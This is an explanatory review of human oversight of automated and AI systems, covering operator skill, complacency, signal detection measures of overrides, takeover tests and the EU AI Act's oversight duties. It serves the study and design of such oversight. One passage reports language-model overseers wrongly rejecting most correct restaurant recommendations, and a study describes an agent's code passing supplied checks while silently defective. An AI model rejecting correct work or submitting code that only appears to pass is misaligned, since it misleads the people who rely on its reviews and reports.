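# Operator skill and judgement in human-in-the-loop safety-critical AI

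## What is the human in the loop supposed to do?

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person called the operator must approve or correct what the automation does, or take over from it, while it is in use. Radiologists check scans that software has already read, drivers watch the road while the car steers, and pilots supervise autopilots. Designers keep an operator because every automated system makes some errors that its engineers did not foresee, and a person may catch them before they do harm.

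*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when they need to reduce a risk. It judges oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a person's presence alone has no value. It can even mislead, because a badly designed role may make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

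### A radiologist, a driver and a pilot

A radiologist working with AI judges its advice. Software examines a CT scan of a patient's head, highlights regions that may show bleeding and attaches a probability. The radiologist looks at the same images and signs a report that agrees or disagrees with the software. The scan does not change while she looks, and she must give an answer on every case. The difficulty is that the software's answer may already be on the screen when she forms her own.

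In partial driving automation (Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body), the car continuously steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. For most of a journey, the driver should watch without intervening. But if the lane markings split at an exit and the car follows the wrong line, the driver has perhaps two seconds to take the wheel. The car may give no warning, because it may not have detected its mistake.

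The pilot's case is a takeover, in which control passes from automation to a person. Suppose ice blocks an airliner's speed sensors at cruising height and the autopilot disconnects with a loud alarm. The alarm alerts the pilots, so they don't have to detect that something has happened. They do have to work out which instruments they can still trust, and fly by hand an aircraft that the autopilot has been flying for hours. Drivers also take over from automation, sometimes when the car prompts them and sometimes on their own initiative.

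These jobs differ in how skilled the person has to be. A radiologist who distrusts the software can ignore its answer and read the scan herself, and a driver can often brake, but a pilot cannot stop in mid-air. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort designs by how much the person's answer can change the outcome. In the most limited designs, the person can only stop the machine or let it run. In others, the person makes the final choice or works back and forth with the machine throughout. Recognising that something is wrong takes less skill than correcting it. Chiodo and colleagues point out that if the person must correct the output and cannot simply abort the task, the design in effect requires someone as capable as the machine at that task.

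### The steps of an intervention

A successful intervention has four steps: the operator must notice that something is off, understand what it is, decide to override, and act in time. An override is any decision that departs from the automation's output or takes control away from it. At 110 km/h a car covers about 30 metres every second, so a driver who completes the first three steps correctly but takes four seconds to do so has travelled about 120 metres before acting.

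An intervention succeeds only if all four steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If an operator succeeds at each step 90% of the time, given success at the earlier steps, the whole intervention succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the same operator notices only 45% of failures, the success rate drops to about 33%, and perfect performance at the other three steps would raise it only to 45%. Training drivers to steer around obstacles therefore does little to help a driver who is looking at a phone.

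For this reason it helps to keep apart several things that everyday talk puts together under "a competent operator".

Skill is the operator's measured performance on the task without the automation. Years of experience are at best a rough substitute for this measurement. Judgement is how well the operator decides when to follow the automation and when to override it. Attention is whether the operator is looking at and thinking about the right thing at the moment of failure.

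Skill, judgement and attention can each fail while the other two hold. A radiologist may study a scan closely, with a healthy distrust of the software, and still miss a faint bleed because she has never learned to recognise that pattern, which is a failure of skill. Another radiologist may see the bleed, which she would have reported if reading alone, but talk herself out of it because the software displays "no haemorrhage detected". Her skill and attention were fine, but her judgement failed. A driver with twenty accident-free years who knows that the car is unreliable at lane splits may still glance down at the wrong moment. That is a failure of attention, and more driving lessons would not have prevented it.

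An operator with all of these qualities can still fail because of the system around them. The alert may come too late, or the hospital may allow too little time per scan for a real second look. Chiodo and colleagues list workflow and interface failures separately from failures of the person. They also cite four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and others: an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on one's own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. The power to intervene depends mostly on whoever designs the job.

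Two further terms describe what goes wrong when people work with automation for a while. Automation complacency means monitoring a system less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant, so someone who rarely checks a system that almost never fails may not be complacent. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice (a commission error) or missing something because the machine did not flag it (an omission error). The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A doctor can scrutinise every recommendation and still be persuaded by a bad one, which is bias without complacency. A driver who ignores the road for an hour in which the car makes no mistakes has been complacent, but accident records would not reveal the problem.

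### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of why the operator's job is hard is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process industries, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. Operators are left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. They monitor the automation and take over, or call someone who can, when it goes wrong.

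One task of the human in the loop is to take over control from the automation. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. Bainbridge argued that physical skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching the automation may have become a novice again. Such an operator has to act and wait to see what happens, and then cannot tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. The loss of skill matters more because people take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

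Operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves also becomes harder to recall when they rarely use it. They acquire this knowledge by acting and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never have those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. In manual plants, they would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in immediately does not have that time.

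Bainbridge thought pure monitoring was close to impossible for people. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, she wrote that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the deviation is too large to control. And if a company installed a computer because it decides faster and better than people, operators cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

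Both remaining jobs therefore need practice, which automation takes away. The better the automation, the less often the operator has to act, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge argues from cases and other people's experiments, and does not estimate how large any of these effects are. Her argument also fits some of the three operators better than others. The half-hour limit applies most naturally to a driver on an empty motorway or a pilot in cruise. A radiologist has a new image to judge every few minutes and can check the software against the scan itself, a check that Bainbridge's plant operator often lacked. Bainbridge also acknowledged that automation can help. She cited simulator work by Ephrath and Young in which an autopilot improved overall control in a complex cockpit, although people controlled a single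 process better by hand. Measurements are needed to establish whether people who work with AI lose their unaided ability, an effect known as deskilling.

### When an operator improves the result

Even a skilled and attentive operator can make the combined system worse, and simple arithmetic shows when. Take a task with two possible answers, such as bleeding or no bleeding. Let *e* be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, *h* the share of those errors that the operator catches, and *f* the share of the AI's correct outputs that the operator wrongly overrides. With only two answers, overriding a wrong output always yields the right one, and overriding a right output always yields a wrong one. The error that remains is

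final error = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term represents the AI errors that the operator doesn't catch, and the second represents the errors that the operator introduces. The following example compares three hypothetical operators working with an AI that errs in 5% of cases and then with one that errs in 1%.

| Errors caught (*h*) | Correct outputs overridden (*f*) | *h*/*f* | Final error, AI alone 5% | Final error, AI alone 1% |
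|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 40 | 2.9% | 2.18% |
| 40% | 1% | 40 | 3.95% | 1.59% |
| 40% | 5% | 8 | 7.75% | 5.55% |

With the AI that has a 5% error rate, the operator who catches 80% of errors cuts the total error rate to 2.9%. Of the two operators who catch 40%, one improves on the AI and the other does worse than the AI alone, only because the second overrides more correct outputs. Correct outputs make up 95% of the total, so overriding one in twenty of them adds 4.75 percentage points of error.

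The operator removes *eh* of error and adds (1 − *e*)*f*. If both kinds of error cost the same, the operator helps only when

*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The right-hand side is 19 when the AI errs in 5% of cases and 99 when it errs in 1%. An operator with a ratio of 40 is therefore useful with the first AI and harmful with the second, even though their skill is the same. At an error rate of 1%, an operator who overrides 2% of correct outputs would do more harm than good even if they caught every mistake, because their ratio would be only 50.

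Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the designs with the greatest potential for safety are those that rely most on human input. That holds only if the extra input is right often enough, and the required accuracy rises as the machine improves. In practice, *h* and *f* also tend to move together, because a more suspicious operator usually catches more errors and rejects more good outputs. Researchers therefore measure the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones (discriminability, d′) separately from the general readiness to reject (the criterion, *c*).

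Equal costs are rarely realistic. Write *M* for the cost of an AI error that the operator lets through and *N* for the cost of a needless override. The condition becomes

*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)*N* / (*e* *M*)

If a missed error costs twenty times as much as a needless override, the threshold at *e* = 5% falls from 19 to 0.95, and all three operators in the table are worth having. Driving is often an extreme case. Taking the wheel for a moment when the car was doing fine usually costs almost nothing, and failing to take it can kill someone. With a cost ratio of 1,000 and an AI that errs in one situation in a thousand, the threshold is about 1. What matters then is almost entirely *h*, the share of dangerous errors that the driver catches in time. (A needless swerve or hard braking is another matter.)

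In medicine a single cost ratio can mislead, because wrongly overriding a flag misses a disease, while wrongly overriding an all-clear raises a false alarm. Suppose an AI reads scans from 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have the disease. It flags 9 of those 10 and also 49 healthy people, so it makes 50 errors and *e* is again 5%. But it is wrong on 49 of the 58 flagged scans and on only one of the 942 unflagged scans. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, almost any radiologist improves results by reviewing the flagged scans, where the threshold is 9/49, or about 0.18. On the unflagged scans the threshold is 941. If a missed disease is twenty times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold rises to about 3.7 for flagged scans and falls to about 47 for unflagged ones. An average over all 1,000 scans would hide this difference, and a hospital could reasonably want its radiologists to treat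 the two groups differently.

When a task has more than two possible answers, or when the operator has to fly the aircraft after rejecting the autopilot's behaviour, *h* should count only the errors that the operator corrects. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with another has not corrected the error. It also makes sense to compare the combined error rate with the operator's rate without the AI. If a radiologist working alone would err in 3% of cases, a combined error rate of 3.95% is better than the AI's 5% but worse than the radiologist's 3%. Gaube and colleagues describe three grades of effective oversight. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person judges when to rely on the AI well enough that the pair can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The other two are error detection and handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits.

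### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes human oversight compulsory for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the companies that provide such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard or override that output, and intervene or stop the system. These abilities are close to the four steps of an intervention. The article also mentions automation bias, but requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the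 necessary support.

Neither article sets a catch rate, a limit on needless overrides or a test of competence. Technical standards could supply some of that detail, but they are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had by then published one of the expected standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

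Partly because of the delay, the European Parliament and the Council postponed the oversight duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

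Of the three operators, only the radiologist falls directly within these two articles, through the rules for medical devices, and this may change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B, and the oversight articles are not among them. EU health ministers were still discussing the reform at the end of September 2026, when the German TÜV association, which represents technical inspection companies, warned against the move in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Cars and aircraft are already in Section B. For civil aviation, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes the sector's rules.

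## How is an operator's performance measured?

European law requires overseers to be competent but doesn't specify how to test their competence. To test it, a hospital might start by measuring how often a radiologist and the AI together reach the right answer. This combined accuracy matters to patients, but it is a poor measure of what the radiologist contributes.

### Accuracy with AI mostly reflects the AI

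If the AI is right on 95% of scans, a radiologist who approves every output without looking at an image scores 95%. A colleague who studies every scan, catches 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs scores 92.25%. The second radiologist makes the results worse, but the ranking doesn't show that the first would approve anything. If a faulty update cut the AI's accuracy to 70%, the first radiologist's score would drop to 70%, while the second, with the same catch and override rates, would score 78.5%.

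Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use the term "AI floor" for the score that anyone can get without skill, for instance by copying the AI's answer (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*). They calculate that if copying succeeds on half of the attempts at a question, the question gives only a third as much information about people whose ability matches its difficulty. A test then needs three times as many such questions to measure those people as precisely as it would without copying. The calculation assumes that people who cannot do a task fall back on copying, and the supporting evidence comes from simulated candidates. Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of this kind.

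Splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows what the operator contributed. Copying the AI always succeeds when it is right, so departing from its answer can only make those results worse. Any success in the remaining cases is due to the operator, because copying a wrong answer always fails.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, made this split across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including studies of skin cancer and colonoscopy. The AI was right 77% of the time. Their estimates imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong, for an average gain of roughly three points over all cases. The average alone does not show that the advice also led people into errors they would have avoided without it.

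### The operator as a detector of errors

Splitting the results gives the two rates from the previous section for each operator, errors caught (*h*) and correct outputs overridden (*f*). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed interpreting such rates with signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception. Here the signal the operator has to detect is a wrong output.

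Signal detection theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the operator, who rejects it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but suspicion varies, so some correct outputs look worse than some wrong ones. In an example from *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), suspicion averages 0 for correct outputs and 2 for wrong ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 rejects 93% of the wrong outputs and 31% of the correct ones. Raising the threshold to 1.5 leaves the averages as far apart as before, but the operator now rejects only 69% of the wrong outputs and 7% of the correct ones.

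The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is the discriminability *d′*. The criterion *c* is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between them. Nobody can observe an operator's suspicion directly, but both quantities follow from *h* and *f*:

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(2%) is about −2.05. A *d′* of zero means that the operator rejects wrong and correct outputs equally often. A positive *c* means reluctance to reject, and a negative *c* means readiness to reject. For the three hypothetical operators of the previous section, the formulas give:

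| Operator | Errors caught (*h*) | Correct outputs overridden (*f*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |
| B | 40% | 1% | 2.07 | 1.29 |
| C | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |

B and C catch the same share of errors, but C overrides five times as many correct outputs, so C is worse at telling errors from correct outputs. A catches twice as many errors as B and overrides slightly more correct outputs. Part of A's lead comes from being more willing to override, since B would catch about 51% of errors if B relaxed the criterion enough to override 2% of correct outputs, as A does. The rest comes from better discrimination.

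An operator can also catch many more errors without getting any better at recognising them. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model reviewers with a *d′* of 1.645. These reviewers catch 50% of errors if they reject 5% of correct work, and 78.9% if they reject 20% of it. Their criterion drops from 0.82 to 0.02, but their *d′* stays the same. A manager who counted only caught errors would see a large improvement. But if the AI errs in 5% of cases and every rejection of correct work produces an error, the final error rate rises from about 7% to about 20%.

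*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which the overseers were AI models rather than people. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Together they caught at least 99% of the planted errors, regardless of how detailed an account of the recommender's checks came with each recommendation. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

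Data from Berger and colleagues show a similar pattern in people. When a person's first answer differed from the AI's, the person kept it 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, which matches operator A's catch rate, but also 66% of the time if the AI was right. Those rates give a *d′* of only about 0.43 and a *c* of about −0.63. The figures cover only disagreements, which are probably harder than the average case, so they do not measure these people's overall performance. They do suggest that people mostly stuck with their first answer and were poor at telling when the AI was right.

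### How suspicious should an operator be?

The best criterion depends on how often the AI errs and on what each kind of mistake costs. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule, which for the model above comes to

*c*\* = ln[(1 − *e*)*N* / (*eM*)] / *d′*

The expression inside the logarithm is the previous section's threshold for *h*/*f*, where *M* is how bad a missed error is and *N* is how bad a needless override is. If *e* is 5% and *M* equals *N*, operator A's best criterion is about 1.02. A would then catch only 67% of errors but override 0.7% of correct outputs, and the final error rate would fall from 2.9% to 2.3%. If a missed error is twenty times as bad as a needless override, A should move the criterion to about −0.02, catching 93% of errors and overriding 7.6% of correct outputs. An operator who uses the best criterion for one job may therefore trust the AI far too much in another.

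Separating *d′* from *c* also helps to choose a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently. This turned out to be partly because they used different criteria. Radiologists were then told to examine all images with a lenient criterion first, then re-examine the positive ones with a strict criterion. More training in recognising disease would not have removed the disagreement caused by different criteria.

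Software can shift the criterion too. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to judge whether a theme was present, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence before they reported a theme. Their criterion (*c*) was 0.19 lower than that of people without AI, and 0.34 lower if the AI also gave an explanation. Here *c* describes answers to the puzzle, not rejections of the AI, so a lower value does not mean more suspicion of the AI. Berger and colleagues use a third convention, in which a "hit" means following correct advice, so anyone who compares values of *c* across studies has to check what counts as a hit in each.

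### How many errors does a test need?

An operator who catches ten errors out of ten has an *h* of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number caught and one to the total, which gives 10.5/11, or about 95%. That keeps the formula usable, but ten errors are still too few to rank operators. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases estimates a *d′* of 1.645 with a standard error of about 0.25. The gap of 0.68 between operators B and C could be noise in a test of that size.

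If the AI errs in 1% of cases, collecting 100 natural errors takes about 10,000 cases. Testers can instead plant known faults, called seeded errors, in the workflow to see whether the operator catches them. The result then applies to the kinds of error they planted. Frequent seeding may also make operators more suspicious than usual, so *d′* from such a test is likely to carry over to ordinary work better than the raw catch rate.

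Even *d′* is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs. Stanislaw and Todorov note that testers cannot check this from yes-or-no answers. If operators instead rate how likely each output is to be wrong, testers can plot *h* against *f* for every possible cut-off. The area under that curve measures discrimination without depending on any one criterion. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

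### Confidence and calibration

Confidence ratings can also show whether operators know how reliable they are. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, and its simplest measure is mean confidence minus the share of correct answers. A radiologist who reads ten scans with an average confidence of 90% and gets seven right is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and may override good advice as a result.

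Even when the gap between mean confidence and accuracy is zero, an operator's confidence may not be useful. Suppose another radiologist reads twenty scans. He is 95% sure on ten of them and 65% sure on the other ten, and he gets eight right in each group. His mean confidence and his accuracy are both 80%, but he is overconfident by 15 points in the first group and underconfident by 15 in the second. His confidence doesn't help identify which scans need another look. A good test compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence as well as overall.

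### Measures of skill

Signal detection and calibration measures describe how an operator works with the machine or how well the operator knows their own limits. Employers often have no direct measure of skill, meaning the operator's unaided performance, so they use years of experience, case volume or certification instead.

Measures of an operator's performance can easily disagree. A specialist who qualified twenty years ago and now mostly manages a department has more years of experience than a trainee who did 300 colonoscopies last year, but has done fewer procedures recently. Certification shows that the specialist once met a minimum standard, but not by how much they exceeded it or whether they still meet it. Only a test would show which of them finds more polyps today.

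Operators with long experience can also lack recent practice. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann, cited by Gan and Gan, recent flying practice predicted performance on a manually flown precision approach better than total flight experience did. Some regulators therefore require recent practice. US airline pilots need at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. US reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass an operating test every year. But three take-offs and landings are little evidence that a pilot can hand-fly at cruising height with faulty speed readings. Case volume is similarly weak evidence of unaided skill if a radiologist reads thousands of scans a year with the AI's answer already on the screen, because few of those scans exercise that skill.

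An unaided test comes closest to measuring skill as defined, but it is still subject to error. A radiologist who gets 45 of 50 scans right scores 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. Peh and colleagues note that people's performance varies widely between tasks, so the score also depends on which cases are in the test. Like accuracy with AI, unaided accuracy mixes discrimination with the criterion. A radiologist who calls nearly everything normal will score well if disease is rare. Testers should therefore use cases like those the radiologist sees at work, and report the share of diseased patients found and the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged.

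Skill measured this way predicts results with AI. In the five studies where Berger and colleagues could compare the same people with and without advice, those who did better alone also did better with the AI. But skill doesn't determine where people set their criterion. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion, *c*. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the finding may not extend to radiologists.

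### Situation awareness and takeovers

A driver or pilot faces a continuously changing situation rather than a series of separate outputs to accept or reject. An operator who has to take control must know what is happening before choosing what to do, and Gaube and colleagues make this awareness a condition for a safe handover. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, uses the engineer Mica Endsley's model, which divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

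In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulator at a moment the operator does not expect, blanks the displays and asks questions, then compares the answers with the simulator's record. A pilot whose speed sensors have iced over might have to give the last altitude and airspeed shown (perception), say which instruments are wrong (understanding) and estimate the altitude one minute later if nobody acts (prediction). A pilot who recalls every reading but cannot identify the faulty instrument lacks the understanding needed to take over.

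The freeze interrupts the task and can lead the operator to prepare for the next freeze. The answers also depend on memory, so a driver who would have braked correctly for a cyclist may not recall the cyclist when asked. Another method is to ask questions while the simulation runs and time the answers, but this adds to the operator's workload. Neither method shows whether the operator can carry out the right action, so researchers also measure the takeover itself.

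Takeover time is usually the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input. Many experiments count an input once the driver turns the wheel by about 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal about 10% of the way. If the car fails without a warning, timing has to start when the failure begins, so the measurement also includes the time the driver needs to notice it. A driver who never reacts has no takeover time, so an average over the drivers who did react will look too good unless the researchers report the others separately.

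Takeover quality describes what happens after the first input. One common measure is the minimum time to collision during the manoeuvre. Time to collision is the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Another common measure is lane deviation, or how far the car strays from its proper path.

In a hypothetical example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) hands over control 180 metres before a stationary vehicle. One driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, swerves without checking the mirror and moves in front of a car that is 12 metres behind and closing at 10 metres per second, which leaves a time to collision of 1.2 seconds. A second driver looks first and brakes only after 3 seconds, with 90 metres left. Braking steadily at 6 metres per second squared, this driver stops 15 metres short of the obstacle, and the time to collision never falls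 below about 2.2 seconds. The first driver reacted twice as fast but came closer to a crash. A slow takeover can be fatal too, because at the same braking rate a driver who waited longer than 3.5 seconds would have hit the stationary vehicle.

### Activity, confidence and detection

A supervisor could skip such tests if the operators who seemed busy and sure of their work were also the ones who caught errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well those signs match error detection. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills supervised a software agent that wrote short programs. Each person did six tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the checks supplied with the task, and in two it passed those checks but contained a silent defect. Participants knew in advance that the checks covered only basic functionality.

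The study separates three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough people say they were. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as inspecting code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39%.

Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often these checks could not have exposed the defect. For example, one program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a member's bill. Running the supplied example again did not reveal this, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. Participants tested risks specific to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of those they produced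 evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of the 35, they did not recognise what the evidence meant.

Participants' confidence was no better a guide to their performance. They missed the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the experiment, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second half, but their confidence barely changed. The calibration gap in this study can't be expressed as a percentage because a five-point rating is not a probability.

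A few signs were more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed the defect, they also spent more of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were useful for comparing one person's tasks, but not for comparing different people. Those who rated their Python skill higher also fixed more silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

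Short coding exercises differ greatly from work in a hospital or a cockpit, and some participants said that the low stakes had made them check less. The catch rate also varied widely with the defect, from 8% for one task to 75% for another, so it reflects the defect as well as the operator. Calculating *d′* would also require the share of correct programs that participants wrongly changed.

The order of the tasks may also have mattered. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference is tentative. If it is real, a test with errors placed close together will overstate how many an operator catches in ordinary work.

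## How can complacency be told apart from reasonable trust?

An operator who misses an error may have been complacent and monitored too little, or may have monitored a sensible amount and looked away at the wrong moment. The coding manual of NASA's incident-reporting system once defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". To show that the assumption was unjustified, an investigator has to know how much the operator checked and how much checking the system needed.

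### The flight simulator experiment

The founding evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports two experiments with 40 people on a desktop flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the main experiment in detail. Its 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. Software did most of the monitoring for them.

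Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a gauge's pointer shifted away from its normal position. If the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. If the software did not detect it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the program reset the gauge.

For one group, the software was equally reliable in every block. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for half of these participants and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to focus on steering and fuel, but also warned that the software was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch any faults it missed.

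In the first ten minutes, the groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, the group with alternating reliability caught more of the software's misses. Its catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant-reliability group stayed low. In the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the software detected no faults. The constant-reliability group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

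These results depended on whether the software's reliability changed, not on how high it was. Participants whose software missed seven faults per block did no better than those whose software missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form a fixed view of automation early on when its reliability stays constant. Later evidence suggests that the level of reliability also matters. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by May and others in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

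Participants may also have learned too little about the software. Someone who noticed only 30% of the seven misses in a block would see about two of them, along with the nine faults that the software caught. That person could reasonably estimate that the software caught about 81% of faults, when it actually caught 56%. By checking rarely, they would miss the evidence that they needed to check more. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model, a network of simple connected units, that reproduces both the basic complacency effect and the effect of changing reliability. Such a network cannot be self-satisfied, so people could also show these effects without being self-satisfied.

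In the other experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. Parasuraman and colleagues found that they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. They could recognise a shifted pointer, so a lack of skill does not explain why people missed it when steering and fuel also needed their attention.

### How often should an operator look?

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacent". It blames the operator for missing a signal when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", according to a passage that the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance quotes in *Complacency*. Someone with several things to watch has to look away from each of them some of the time. If a system rarely fails, the best plan may be to check it rarely, and even the best plan will miss some failures. It is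 circular to infer complacency from a missed failure and then use complacency to explain why the operator missed it.

Accident investigators can easily fall into this circular reasoning. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005, and listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them. Aerossurance warns that the term may have served as a convenient label. In a 2015 near miss at Doncaster, a team walked back along a line open to trains because they had done the same earlier that day without trouble. No automation was involved, but the problem of inference is the same. Whether the team took too great a risk depends on how likely they were to meet a train, which neither the uneventful first walk nor the near miss can establish.

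A small calculation shows what a benchmark for the flight simulation would need. Suppose that one glance covers all four gauges and costs *k* in lost performance on the other tasks, and that each missed failure costs *M*. A failure stays visible for *W* = 10 seconds, so a glance finds it only if it began in the previous ten seconds. If failures begin at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that a glance finds one is about λ*W*. The glance is worth its cost when

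λ*WM* > *k*

Glances less than ten seconds apart partly cover the same period, so the participant never needs to look more often than every ten seconds. With two failures in 600 seconds, a glance has a 1 in 30 chance of finding one, so the participant should look every ten seconds if missing a failure is more than 30 times as bad as making a glance. With seven failures, the chance is 7 in 60 and the threshold falls to about 8.6 times as bad. Below these thresholds, the participant should not look at all. The table gives the combined loss from glances and missed failures under each policy over a ten-minute block, in units of one glance.

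| Cost of one missed failure | Never look, software catches 87.5% | Never look, software catches 56.25% | Look every 10 seconds, either software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 glances | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 20 glances | 40 | 140 | 60 |
| 50 glances | 100 | 350 | 60 |

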